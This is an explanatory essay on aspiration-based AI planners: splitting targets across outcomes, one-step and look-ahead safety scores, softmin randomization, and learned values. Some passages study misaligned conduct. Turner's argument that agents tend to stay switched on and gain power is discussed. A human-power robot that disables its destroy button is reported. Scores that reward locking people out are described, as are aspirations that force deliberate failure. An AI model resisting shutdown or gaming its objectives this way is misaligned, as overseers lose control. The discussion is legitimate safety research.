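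Suppose a robot tracks two metrics, money in euros and apples, listed in that order. It takes a free bus that goes to an orchard or a shop, each with probability ½, and neither metric changes on the way. The orchard pays pickers 4 euros and lets them keep four apples, whereas the shop charges 4 euros for four apples. In both places the robot can also run an errand for 4 euros. Its three reference policies have these expected Totals:

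| Reference policy | Orchard | Shop | Bus ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: do nothing | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2: run the errand | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 3: get apples | (4, 4) | (−4, 4) | (0, 4) |

Each column lists the corners of a reference triangle. The last column is the average of the other two, as the Bellman equations require. The robot has taken the bus with a target of (1, 1), which means an average gain of one euro and one apple.

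### The tracing map

The tracing map converts a single-point target e in the action's simplex into a target for a next state s′ in two steps:

1. Write e as a weighted average of the action's corners, e = sum over i of w_i · Q_i(s, a). If the corners coincide, there are several possible sets of weights, and the planner picks one by some convention.
2. Apply the same weights to the next state's corners: trace(e, s′) = sum over i of w_i · V_i(s′).

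The target (1, 1) has the weights ½, ¼ and ¼. In the orchard, these weights give ¼ · (4, 0) + ¼ · (4, 4) = (2, 1), and in the shop they give ¼ · (4, 0) + ¼ · (−4, 4) = (0, 1). The two new targets average to (1, 1).

Any single point e in the simplex can be split exactly. If we use the same weights for every next state, the new targets are feasible and average to e once the Deltas are added, as shown in the proof that the simplices can replace the feasible sets.

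If the bus cost 1 euro, the triangle for the ride would move one euro to the left, and the robot would have to give the ride a target of (0, 1) to get the same outcome targets of (2, 1) and (0, 1).

The weights can also be read as probabilities for picking one of the reference policies at random. If the robot took the bus and then followed a policy picked with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ to the end, it could expect (2, 1) in the orchard and (0, 1) in the shop. The tracing map uses these expected values as the targets for the next states, but the planner doesn't have to follow the reference policies to meet them.

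Lotteries of this kind are enough in far more general processes, including ones that never end. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that if the expected payoffs are finite under every strategy, a planner can obtain any reachable vector of d expected payoffs by drawing one of at most d+1 deterministic strategies at the start and keeping to it. In their example, a commuter can cycle or wait for a train that a strike often delays. The commuter wants a more than 90 per cent chance of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey of less than 27. No deterministic strategy achieves both, but a lottery between always waiting for the train and giving up to cycle after two attempts does. Unlike the reference policies here, the strategies that Main and Randour mix may need memory.

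### Why a whole set does not split this way

A point (x, y) in the bus ride's triangle has the weights 1 − x/4 − y/4, x/4 and y/4. The tracing maps of the example are therefore

- orchard: (x, y) → (x + y, y)
- shop: (x, y) → (x − y, y)

For any single point, the two slants cancel, since the average of x + y and x − y is x. An early sketch from the SatisfIA project proposed applying the same linear rule to whole target sets, but the slants don't cancel for sets.

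If the target is the square around (1, 1) with a half-width of 0.8, euros and apples may each average between 0.2 and 1.8. The orchard's map turns this square into a parallelogram that leans right, with corners (0.4, 0.2), (2, 0.2), (3.6, 1.8) and (2, 1.8). The shop's map turns it into one that leans left, with corners (0, 0.2), (1.6, 0.2), (0, 1.8) and (−1.6, 1.8). The weighted sum of the two parallelograms is a hexagon. At its widest it reaches from −0.6 to 2.6 euros, twice the width of the square, and its area is one and a half times the square's.

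A robot with these two targets could miss its original target. In the orchard it might pick (3.6, 1.8), the image of the square's upper right corner. In the shop it might pick (1.6, 0.2), the image of the lower right corner. Both are allowed, but they average to 2.6 euros and one apple, which exceeds the limit of 1.8 euros. The exact split would require the robot to pick images of the same point in both places. Nothing ensures this, because the robot only arrives in one of them and picks whichever point there suits its later choices.

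The weighted sum of the mapped sets can be too large but never too small, because every point of the original set splits exactly and so the sum contains the whole original set. The sum is the right size if every next state's simplex is a scaled copy of the action's simplex, with no rotation or shear, but there is no reason to expect that.

With one metric and the minimizing and maximizing policies as references, the whole interval can safely be passed on to the outcomes, because the maps only stretch or squeeze it. This can fail if the upper reference policy scores below the lower one in some state. Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely states. The first reference policy scores 0 in one state and 2 in the other, while the second scores 6 and 0. The action's interval is [1, 3], which the maps turn into [0, 6] in the first state and [0, 2], with the ends swapped, in the second.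 These average to [0, 4], again twice the original width.

### Moving a copy and shrinking it

Dima and colleagues apply the tracing map only to the centre of the set. Let m be the average of the corners of the action-aspiration E(a), so that E(a) − m is the same set moved to the origin. For a next state s′, the planner moves an unrotated copy of the set to the mapped centre:

X(s′) = trace(m, s′) + (E(a) − m)

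This copy may stick out of the next state's simplex, so the planner shrinks it around its centre by the largest factor r(s′), at most 1, that makes it fit:

E(s′) = trace(m, s′) + r(s′) · (E(a) − m)

A suitable shrink factor always exists, because the mapped centre lies in the simplex. The new targets are also consistent. Each shrunken copy lies inside the full-size copy, the centres, with the Deltas included, average to m, and the weighted average of a convex set with itself is the same set. The weighted sum of the new targets therefore lies inside m + (E(a) − m) = E(a).

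In the example, the centres are (2, 1) in the orchard and (0, 1) in the shop. We can find the factor by comparing the room at the centre with the space the square needs, for each side of the triangle.

- The orchard's triangle requires that there be no more apples than euros. At (2, 1) there is room for the difference to shrink by 1. A square with half-width 0.8 needs 1.6, because its upper left corner has 0.8 fewer euros and 0.8 more apples. The factor is 1/1.6 = 0.625. The other two sides leave enough room.
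- The shop's triangle requires that euros and apples add up to at least 0. At (0, 1) the sum is 1, and the square's lower left corner again needs 1.6, so the factor is also 0.625. The sloping upper side, where euros plus twice the apples may not exceed 4, would have allowed 0.83.

Both squares have a half-width of 0.5. The orchard's square covers 1.5 to 2.5 euros, the shop's covers −0.5 to 0.5 euros, and both cover 0.5 to 1.5 apples. Their average is a square around (1, 1) with a half-width of 0.5, well inside the original. A square with a half-width of 0.4 would have passed unchanged.

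The robot's target has lost three eighths of its width and 61 per cent of its area, with no benefit. This is in addition to any narrowing by the shrinking schedule, which the planner applies when it gives targets to actions. The loss is also larger than the averaging rule requires. The rule limits only the average size of the copies, so if one next state has little room, another could have a copy larger than the original.

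On the earlier bus trip with the target [2, 4], for example, the cap of 1 on r(s′) limited the robot's interval at the market to a width of 2. A width of 3 would have been consistent, since the robot reaches the market with probability 2/3 and 2/3 · 3 = 2, the width of the target.

### Clipping the copies

The planner can also clip the copy here, as it can when it gives targets to actions. E(s′) is then the part of X(s′) that lies in Simp(s′), and the targets stay consistent.

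In the orchard, the square loses a small triangle at its upper left corner and keeps 93 per cent of its area. In the shop, it loses two corners and keeps 91 per cent. Shrinking kept 39 per cent in both places. The clipped sets also cover the whole permitted range of money. The robot can aim for at most 2.8 euros in the orchard and 0.8 in the shop, which average to the original limit of 1.8.

This again makes the shape more complicated. The square has become a polygon with five corners in the orchard and six in the shop. With two metrics this is manageable, because a polygon has only as many corners as sides. With eight metrics, a box starts with 16 faces and each cut can add nine. Ten steps with two cuts each could therefore bring the total to 196 faces, and a set with 196 faces in eight dimensions can have up to about 56 million corners. A real run would rarely come close to these numbers,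 since later cuts often remove faces that earlier cuts added.

Clipping also shifts the centre. The planner takes a set's centre to be the average of its corners. Cutting off one corner replaces it with two, which pulls the average towards the cut. In the orchard, the centre moves from (2, 1) to (1.96, 1.04). Over both places, the average centre is about (1.00, 1.05), which is still inside the target, but shrinking would have left it at exactly (1, 1).

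### Only the state that occurs

To compute trace(m, s′) and the factor r(s′), the planner needs the corners of the action's simplex and of one next state's simplex. It doesn't need the targets or probabilities of the other possible next states, because the values Q_i(s, a), computed in backward passes before the episode, already account for those states. The planner can therefore take the action, observe the next state, and compute the target for that state alone. The result is the same as if it had computed every target in advance, so waiting doesn't affect the guarantee.

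The slowest step is fitting the copy into the simplex, which is a linear program with one condition for each pair of a corner of the target and a face of the simplex. If the target has k_v corners, the bound that Dima and colleagues use for such programs gives a time of order (k_v · d)^1.5 · L, where L again reflects the numerical precision. For a target that is itself a simplex, this is d^3 · L. Choosing the action took d^4 · |A| · L, so converting the target afterwards adds little. The conversion time does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.

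### Other valid splits

The tracing map produces one consistent split, but there are usually infinitely many. The robot could also split (1, 1) into (2.5, 1) for the orchard and (−0.5, 1) for the shop. Both points lie in their triangles, and their average is (1, 1). Here are four splits that differ only in how they distribute the money:

| Orchard target | Shop target | Largest half-width that fits (orchard, shop) | Variance of money from this step |
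|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 0.33 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1), tracing map | (0, 1), tracing map | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| (2.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.25 |

The first split makes the target independent of where the bus goes. If both places also offered a way to get exactly one euro and one apple, the robot could bring home (1, 1) every time. Under the tracing map, the variance of the robot's money is at least 1 whatever it does later. However, the first split puts the orchard's target on the edge of its triangle, which leaves no room for a square. And if the robot can do only what its reference policies do, the variance is 7 for all four splits, because later draws make up the difference.

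The tracing map also doesn't keep the sets as large as possible. If the robot aimed for (2, 0.9) in the orchard and (0, 1.1) in the shop, squares with a half-width of 0.55 would fit in both places, compared with 0.5 for the tracing map.

The tracing map also doesn't compensate for luck. Suppose the robot always finds 2 euros on the way to the orchard and nothing on the way to the shop. The triangle for the ride moves one euro to the right, and a target of (2, 1) for the ride again becomes (2, 1) in the orchard and (0, 1) in the shop. Counting the 2 euros, the robot expects to end up with 4 euros if the bus goes to the orchard and none if it goes to the shop. A target of (1, 1) in both places would give 3 euros and 1 euro instead.

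A designer may also care about where the robot acts. If the shop is crowded and the robot might knock something over, the split into (2, 2) for the orchard and (0, 0) for the shop lets it stand still in the shop. In the orchard, it then does nothing half the time and picks apples the other half. The tracing map can't produce this split, because the weights that give the orchard its apples also apply in the shop.

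To choose freely among all splits, the planner would have to fix the targets of all possible next states together before it acts. Even for a single-point target, this is a linear program with d unknowns for each next state. By the same bound as before, solving it for n possible next states takes time on the order of (n · d)^2.5 · L, so a thousand next states take about thirty million times as long as one.

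Part of this freedom is available with much less computation. A planner that stores more than d+1 reference policies can choose among several sets of weights, any of which gives a valid split of a single point. Suppose the robot adds a fourth policy that picks apples in the orchard and does nothing in the shop. Its expected Total for the bus ride is (2, 2), so the robot can write (1, 1) as half of this policy and half of doing nothing. These weights give the targets (2, 2) for the orchard and (0, 0) for the shop, the split that keeps the robot still in the shop. The robot has to choose the weights before it sees where the bus goes, but it can wait until it arrives to compute the target.

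## Can the remaining freedom make the planner safer?

The planner provably meets its target for any choice of candidate actions, so a designer can choose them to avoid harm without putting the target at risk. Whether this helps depends on how many ways there are to meet the target and whether the planner can identify the safer ones.

### How much freedom there is

A memoryless policy is a list of probabilities. In a state with k actions, k − 1 of the probabilities can vary freely, because all k must add up to 1. Summing k − 1 over all states gives the dimension D of the set of policies. For the apple robot, D is 3.

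Maximizing one metric usually fixes every probability, leaving a single policy, which has dimension 0. The apple robot can reach 6 apples only by always walking and always buying two packs. An exact target for d metrics imposes d equations, so the set of policies that meet it usually has dimension D − d, unless the target lies at the edge of the feasible set. With 30 states, two actions in each and ten metrics, that leaves 20 dimensions. If a target set contains more than an edge or a slice of the feasible set, the policies that meet it keep all D dimensions and have positive volume.

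We can calculate this volume for the apple robot. If we draw its probabilities uniformly at random, about 35 per cent of policies have an expected Total between 2 and 3 apples, and only about one in 4,000 comes within 5 per cent of the maximum.

Suppose one per cent of all policies are harmful. Even if all of them meet the target of 2 to 3 apples, they make up at most 0.01/0.35, or about 3 per cent, of the policies that do. A robot that picked at random from the policies that meet the target would therefore be fairly safe. But the near-maximizing policies are so few that all of them could be harmful.

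But the planner picks candidate actions one step at a time instead of picking whole policies at random, so the bound doesn't carry over directly. A designer who wants safe behaviour has to influence those picks.

### Scores that look one step ahead

The SatisfIA project proposed giving each action penalty scores and making actions with low scores more likely to become candidates. Some scores concern performance, meaning how well the result suits the user, and others concern safety. The planner can compute the simplest scores from numbers it already has at the current step.

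One performance score measures how far an action's target is from the state's target:

deviation(s, a) = (e(a) − e)² / (V_max(s) − V_min(s))²

It is meant to keep the Total from varying too much. The planner's draw between a₋ and a₊ alone contributes (1 − p) · (e(a₋) − e)² + p · (e(a₊) − e)² to the variance of the Total, so the variance can't be lower than this. For target sets in several metrics, Dima and colleagues suggest the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

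In the apple-shopping example from *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, with a target of 2.5, taking the bus has a deviation of 0, walking 0.007, and staying at home 0.17. A planner that minimizes the deviation takes the bus even though it has a larger variance, because the deviation, like clipping, doesn't account for variance.

The project worked through two safety scores with a different apple task. An agent has a week to bring home 14 apples. Each day it can harvest or eat up to six, and nothing depends on chance. The obvious moderate plan is to harvest two a day. On the first day, every action still allows 14 apples, so every action has a target of 14 and a deviation of 0, and the deviation score is the same for all of them.

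The first safety score penalizes targets near the ends of an action's interval, because such targets force the planner to be extreme later:

extremity of the target = 4 · (λ − ½)²

Here λ is the relative position of the target in the action's interval, so the score is 0 in the middle and 1 at the ends. If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, it can end the week with anything from a − 36 to a + 36. The middle of that interval is a, so the agent harvests 6 apples, which brings the middle as close as possible to the target of 14. Its new target is 8, so it harvests 6 again and takes the last 2 on the third day. The agent rushes because the score is lowest when there is little left to do.

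The second safety score applies the same formula to the position of an action's Delta among the Deltas of all actions. These run from −6 to 6, so doing nothing is in the middle. The agent does nothing for four days. On the fifth, it must take at least two apples to still be able to reach 14, and on each of the last two days it must harvest six.

The project then added the two scores, and its calculation produced a rush that was only slightly gentler. That calculation uses the squared distances (14 − a)² and a² as they are. The scores as defined first divide the distances by the widths of the intervals, which are 72 and 12 on the first day, and this gives the Delta much more weight. With that scaling the agent puts the work off instead:

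| What the agent minimizes | Apples per day |
|---|---|
| Extremity of the target | 6, 6, 2, then none |
| Extremity of the Delta | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the unscaled squared distances | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day |
| Sum of the scores as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

None of these scores takes later days into account. Looking ahead solves the problem in this example. If the agent harvests a apples on the first day and still reaches 14, the sum of its squared daily harvests is at least a² + (14 − a)²/6. This is lowest at a = 2, and the same reasoning gives 2 on every later day.

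### Variance and default behaviour

Dima and colleagues describe several scores that look ahead to the end of the episode, and one of them is the exact variance of the Total. Let M(s, a) be the expected square of the Total still to come after action a. If the next Delta is f and the rest of the Total is R, then (f + R)² = f² + 2 · f · R + R². Taking expectations gives a recursion:

M(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f² + 2 · f · V(s′) + sum over a′ of π(a′ | s′) · M(s′, a′)]

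The variance after action a is M(s, a) − Q(s, a)². M, V and Q also depend on the planner's current target, which the formulas omit. With several metrics, squared lengths replace squares, and the formula gives the sum of the metrics' variances.

For the bus ride with a target of 2.5, the target at the market is 3.75, so M there is ¾ · 9 + ¼ · 36 = 15.75. M for the ride is 2/3 · 15.75 = 10.5, and the variance is 10.5 − 2.5² = 4.25. Walking and staying at home each have a variance of 0, so this score favours the better plan.

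However, the score leaves out the variance added by the random draw between the candidates. If the robot could also pick exactly two apples in the garden, that option would have a variance of 0, just like staying at home. But mixing it with walking would give an overall variance of 0.25, compared with 1.25 for mixing staying at home with walking.

Adding (e(a) − e)² to each action's variance corrects this, because the average of these sums, weighted by the planner's probabilities, is the variance of the Total. Yet a planner that minimizes the corrected score separately for each role picks walking and the bus. Walking has the lowest score among the over-achievers, 0.25, and among the under-achievers the bus has 4.25 and staying at home 6.25. The bus can meet the target alone, so it gets all the probability. To minimize the variance, the planner would have to compare pairs of actions, which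 the project avoids.

Another score compares the planner with a default policy, which could come from observing how people do similar tasks. At each step, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the planner's probability for the chosen action and the default policy's. The expected sum over the episode is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A candidate's probability isn't available until the planner has solved the linear program, so Dima and colleagues suggest an estimate such as 1/(d + 2), which treats all candidates as equally likely.

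Suppose that people who need apples walk 80 per cent of the time, take the bus 19 per cent of the time and stay at home 1 per cent of the time. With one metric, the estimate is 1/3 for each action. Counting only the first step, the scores are ln(0.333/0.8) = −0.9 for walking, 0.6 for the bus and 3.5 for staying at home. An action that people never take gets an infinite score, which amounts to a ban.

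A planner with a low divergence from its default policy can still make a rare accident much more likely. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance under the default, a planner with a total divergence of 1 can raise that chance to about 9.5 per cent, because the divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios over all outcomes. A quantilizer that makes no plan more than 2.7 times as likely as the default does (a logarithm of about 1) keeps the accident's probability below three in a million.

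If the planner's model is imperfect, a score could also favour actions likely to improve the model. Dima and colleagues mention this but don't develop it.

### Disordering potential

Dima and colleagues' first safety score, the disordering potential, is meant to keep the agent out of states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through an internal failure or on purpose. They relate it to fail-safety and, more loosely, to limiting an agent's power.

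Shannon entropy measures unpredictability. It is 0 for a certain outcome and log n for n equally likely outcomes. The disordering potential of a state is the largest entropy that any policy could give to the course of events from there on. Let H(s) be this maximum from state s, and H(s, a) the maximum after action a. At terminal states H is 0. After an action, the environment adds its own randomness:

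H(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

In a state, the agent chooses probabilities p(a) to make the following sum as large as possible:

sum over a of p(a) · [H(s, a) − log p(a)]

We can find the maximum in four steps:

1. Raising p(a) slightly changes the sum at the rate H(s, a) − log p(a) − 1. At the maximum this rate is the same for all actions, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another.
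2. So H(s, a) − log p(a) equals the same number c for every action, and p(a) = exp(H(s, a) − c).
3. The probabilities add up to 1, which gives exp(c) = sum over a of exp(H(s, a)).
4. The sum to be maximized is the average of H(s, a) − log p(a), which is c for every action. The maximum is therefore c.

The result is a recursion of the type known as log-sum-exp:

H(s) = log [sum over a of exp(H(s, a))]

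One backward pass before the episode is enough to compute it, because it doesn't depend on the planner's targets or on how the planner will behave.

In a deterministic world, H(s, a) is the H of the next state, so exp(H(s)) is the sum of exp(H) over the next states. Since exp(H) is 1 at the end of the episode, exp(H(s)) is the number of possible trajectories from s. The disordering potential H(s) is the logarithm of that number.

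For the apple robot, the score is ln 2 at the market, where there are two options, ln 2 for walking, and 0 for staying at home. For the bus it is ln 3, because the robot can make three outcomes equally likely: the bus fails, the robot buys one pack, or it buys two. In the task with 14 apples, the agent has 13 options a day whatever it did before, so the score is the same for all actions and can't prevent rushing or putting off the work.

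Dima and colleagues define the score as an entropy of states, but their recursion also counts choices between actions. If two buttons lead to the same next state, the second button adds ln 2 to the score even though the states are just as predictable. The score also depends on how detailed the model is. If the model records which of a hundred identical bags the robot takes, the score for shopping rises by ln 100, or about 4.6.

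A more serious problem is that the score measures how unpredictable outcomes are rather than how harmful they are. Suppose one action lets a robot choose between ten harmless rooms, and another is certain to burn the house down and end the episode. The rooms score ln 10, or about 2.3, and the fire scores 0. Lower is better, so the fire scores better. The score also includes people's unpredictability, because their behaviour is part of the transition probabilities. A robot could therefore lower its score by locking a door so that nobody can come in.

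The SatisfIA project also suggested scoring side effects by the expected distance between the first state and the last. This score could penalize the fire, but only if the designer supplies a measure of distance in which a burnt house is far from an intact one. The measure would have to capture what people care about, and the approach was supposed to make that kind of specification less critical.

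### Why the choice stays random

A planner that always picked the candidate with the lowest score would be optimizing again. Dima and colleagues therefore combine the scores g_1, g_2 and so on with weights α_1, α_2 and so on, and use a softmin choice:

probability of picking a ∝ exp(−β · [α_1 · g_1(a) + α_2 · g_2(a) + …])

With β = 0, all actions on the list are equally likely, and as β grows, the choice approaches strict minimization. Dima and colleagues consider randomness itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. The SatisfIA project adds that any list of safety criteria will probably leave something out, so the combined score would be another misspecified objective.

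The project also suggests setting β = η / (largest L − smallest L), where L is the combined score. This makes the most likely action e^η times as likely as the least likely one. Suppose the apple robot uses the disordering potential to pick its free candidate, and e^η is 10. It then picks staying at home with a probability of 75 per cent, walking with 17.5 per cent and the bus with 7.5 per cent. The target still determines how often the robot carries out the action it picked.

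This fixed ratio offers little protection when there are many harmful actions. If a state has one safe action and a thousand harmful ones that are each a tenth as likely, the planner picks the safe one only about 1 per cent of the time. Small risks also add up over long episodes. A 1 per cent chance of a harmful action at each step becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one over a hundred steps.

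Filters can exclude actions altogether. In the project's example, the planner keeps only actions whose first score lies in the lowest tenth of the range between the smallest and largest scores. It then filters by the second score, and so on, and makes a softmin choice using the last score. If the planner filters each role's list separately, at least one action always remains on each list, so the guarantee still holds. But the filter is relative, so an extremely bad action makes it easier for the others to pass. For example, a score of 5 passes when the scores are 0, 5 and 100, but not when they are 0, 5 and 10. If all actions are bad, the least bad ones still pass.

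Adding up scores has the drawback that a very good value on one can make up for a very bad value on another. To limit this, the project borrows a formula from economics, for scores L_i between 0 and 1 and weights b_i that add up to 1:

L = 1 − [sum over i of b_i · (1 − L_i)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it becomes the largest of the scores. For example, suppose two criteria have equal weight, and one action scores 0 and 0.9 while another scores 0.5 on both. The average is 0.45 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks better. With ρ = −1 the results are 0.82 and 0.5, so the second looks better. When ρ is negative, a score of 1 on any criterion gives the worst possible overall score, whatever the other scores are.

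### Are harmful ways of meeting a target rare?

Random choice is safe only if most of the options are safe. Heitzig doubts that this holds in general and gives that doubt as a reason for adding explicit safety criteria.

The 14-apples task shows how the earlier volume argument can fail. Suppose the action probabilities depend only on the day, and we draw them uniformly at random. Across these policies, the expected harvest averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 apples. A target of 14 is more than five standard deviations away, so only a tiny fraction of the policies meet it. Even if harmful policies are very rare overall, they could make up most of that fraction. The volume argument therefore works for targets close to what undirected behaviour would achieve, and users seldom need a capable agent for those.

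If harmful options are common, much depends on the scores, which have flaws. The softmin choice limits the damage from a flawed score but doesn't remove it. In the house example, any positive β makes the fire more likely than a uniform choice between the two actions would. A larger β helps where the score is right and hurts where it is wrong, so designers need some idea of how often the score is wrong to choose β sensibly.

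### Would such a planner seek power?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that changing the decision rule doesn't remove the incentive to gain power, meaning access to more outcomes. In his example, a robot chooses between a cherry on one side and an apple or a banana on the other. For every way of valuing the fruits that leads the robot to the cherry, swapping the cherry's value with the apple's or the banana's leads it to the other side. So valuations that lead it to the side with two fruits are at least twice as common as those that lead it to the cherry.

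The argument needs only a rule under which swapping the values also swaps the choices, so the robot doesn't have to maximize. Turner calls such rules retargetable. Satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and agents that accept a plan only if its expected utility is exactly 1 all follow such rules. These last agents closely resemble a planner with an aspiration. Staying switched on and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes within reach, so Turner concluded that no rule based on expected utility, however clever, avoids the tendency to do both. He and Prasad Tadepalli published the theory in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), where they found that retargetability is sufficient for such tendencies.

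Heitzig accepts the argument for maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers. But he said he had seen no formal proof of the general claim, and suspected that it assumes an agent that chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies. His planner would use explicit safety criteria instead.

Turner's result doesn't depend on a uniform choice, and one of his theorems covers any rule based only on expected utility. But Heitzig has a point about the criteria, because Turner himself lists decision rules with a built-in bias towards low-power outcomes among the ways to avoid the result. Whether a score supplies such a bias depends on what it measures. The variance of the Total doesn't, because it moves with the values when we swap them between outcomes. The disordering potential and the divergence from a default policy can supply one, because they depend on states and actions and stay the same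 when we swap the values.

Even a good score can't help much if meeting the target requires power. Suppose a robot can enter a closet, which has only one ending, or a workshop, where it can choose among ten. One of the eleven endings yields an apple, and the target is half an apple on average. The apple is in the workshop in ten of the eleven possible cases, and the one-metric algorithm with clipping then always sends the robot there. A different split could send it there only half the time, with a target of a whole apple once inside, but no valid split could send it there less often. If the apple is in the closet, the robot still enters the workshop half the time.

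The theorems count all ways of assigning values to outcomes, including ones that nobody would give to an agent, and Turner acknowledges this as a limitation. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the kind of power-seeking needed to support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk.

### Is maximization the main danger?

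In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig argues that powerful agents should not optimize anything, because nobody can specify human welfare well enough for them to optimize it safely. He regards this restriction as necessary but not sufficient for safety. One reader of the post questioned the focus on maximization, replying that the danger comes from any highly competent agent whose goals don't match ours. A world that is 10 per cent paperclips and 90 per cent other things we don't care about would be no better than one full of paperclips. An agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips might also eliminate humanity to make sure it gets them.

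Heitzig answered that people might survive in a world that is 10 per cent paperclips, and that no agent can have goals that match everyone's, because people disagree. In another discussion, he said that a system should reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. The aspiration planner doesn't include either safeguard.

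To prevent the planner from maximizing its chance of success, Heitzig wants the aspiration to specify a probability of success well below 100 per cent. This removes the incentive to eliminate every last risk, but it can force the planner to fail on purpose. That happens, for example, if ordinary behaviour would succeed 99 per cent of the time and the aspiration allows at most 97 per cent. An aspiration that allows anything from 95 to 100 per cent avoids this problem, but it doesn't rule out maximizing.

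Another reader objected that a non-optimizing agent is not a coherent idea, because any agent that can't be tricked into losing trades behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. Heitzig replied that any deterministic program trivially does this, since it maximizes the function that is 1 for its actual output and 0 for everything else. He cares whether the behaviour was produced by a search for the maximum of some objective.

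Heitzig's own planner blurs this distinction. In the same discussion, he counted quantilizers as optimizers because they maximize a modified objective. The softmin choice similarly minimizes the expected penalty minus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Whether we call this optimization makes little difference, since a softmin choice spreads its probability widely when β is small and behaves almost like a strict minimizer when β is large.

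### Has anyone measured the effect on safety?

Dima and colleagues report no experiment that tests whether any of their scores makes a planner safer. Their numerical tests concern the search for reference policies, and the grid video illustrates how targets shrink. SatisfIA's website describes plans to simulate agents in test environments such as AI safety gridworlds, which are small artificial worlds with built-in hazards, but it gives no results. In the discussion of his agenda, Heitzig also announced a study of whether policies that don't maximize a flawed metric do better on the true goal. So these scores can be judged only by theory and worked examples, and some of the examples count against them.

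Heitzig's later work with Ram Potham takes a different direction. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace aspirations with a single objective. Their robot has no user-given target for a Total. It tries to increase the long-term power of the people around it, where a person's power is their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. In the 2026 version, individual power is

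I(s) = log2 [sum over goals g of C(g, s)^ζ]

Here C(g, s) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g from state s, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options. A person who can choose freely between k goals has a power of log2 k. Like the disordering potential in a deterministic world, power is a logarithmic count of options, but it counts humans' options instead of the agent's. The robot tries to increase this power.

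People's power is then combined in a way that protects those with the least. In the 2025 version, if someone's last binary choice is taken away, no gain for one other person who already has at least a binary choice can make up for it.

Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses actions by softmax, so actions that lead to more human power are more likely but none is excluded. They avoid full maximization because their metrics will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, which maximization could drive to undesirable levels. They mention that a designer could instead optimize another quantity and use human power as a constraint, for example by forbidding it to fall below its initial value, but note that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. They analyse only policies that depend on human power alone. In principle, the metric could also serve as a safety score in the aspiration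 planner, with a penalty for low human power.

The new objective also has risks. In a simplified model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter values, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button enabled. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot could gain more power than it gives to people, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

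They did test the 2025 version in a small gridworld, where a locked door separates a person from a goal the robot doesn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is evidence that maximizing human power can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple setting. The 2026 paper leaves further empirical tests to a companion paper.

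## Does the method work when values are learned rather than computed?

An agent without a model, or with one too large to compute from, has to estimate its values from experience. The one-metric algorithm in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* allows this, since its first step is to "compute (or learn)" the ends of the intervals. But its guarantee assumes a correct model of state transitions, and learned values are usually somewhat wrong.

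Q-learning is a standard way to estimate values. The agent keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for its last action part of the way towards the reward it just received (the counterpart of the Delta) plus the highest estimate in the new state.

### Ranking actions and measuring them

A maximizer only needs to know which action is best. Suppose the apple robot has learned every value correctly, except that it expects at most 3 apples from taking the bus when the true maximum is 4. If it maximizes, this error is harmless because walking, which can bring 6, is still the best action.

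If the robot has a target of 2.5 and takes the bus, it overshoots because it underestimates the bus. It places the target halfway up the interval from 2 to 3, but the target is a quarter of the way up the true interval from 2 to 4. It therefore aims for 4.5 at the market instead of 3.75, and brings home 2/3 · 4.5 = 3 apples on average.

We can calculate such a miss exactly. For each end of an action's interval, let the gap be the true average of the Delta plus the next state's learned value, minus the learned value of the action. If the target has the relative position λ, the miss at that step is

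(1 − λ) · gap at the lower end + λ · gap at the upper end.

For the bus, this is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½. As long as the targets stay within the learned intervals, the expected misses add up over the steps, as model errors do.

Small gaps can therefore add up to a large error in a long task. Suppose the agent that can buy one apple a day for 100 days has learned values that count each apple as 0.8. Every value is 20 per cent too low, so the ranking is still correct, and a maximizer would still buy an apple every day. But an agent with a target of 50 subtracts only 0.8 from it for each apple it buys, so it ends up with 62 or 63 apples.

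With the same wrong values, an agent that lowers its target by the number of apples it actually receives stops at exactly 50 apples. This subtraction corrects for bad estimates because it counts real rewards, while rescaling uses only the estimates. Subtraction can still fail after a windfall that the agent can't give back.

### A fixed relative target

Dumas began the 2023 experiments with the simpler agent, which has no target return. In every state, it aims for the same fraction λ of the way from its lowest estimate to its highest.

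Learning the values takes only a small change to Q-learning. The agent moves its estimate towards the reward plus the intermediate point in the new state, instead of the reward plus the highest estimate there. With λ = 1 the agent is an ordinary maximizer, and with λ = 0 it is a minimizer. Another intern proved that the estimates converge for every λ.

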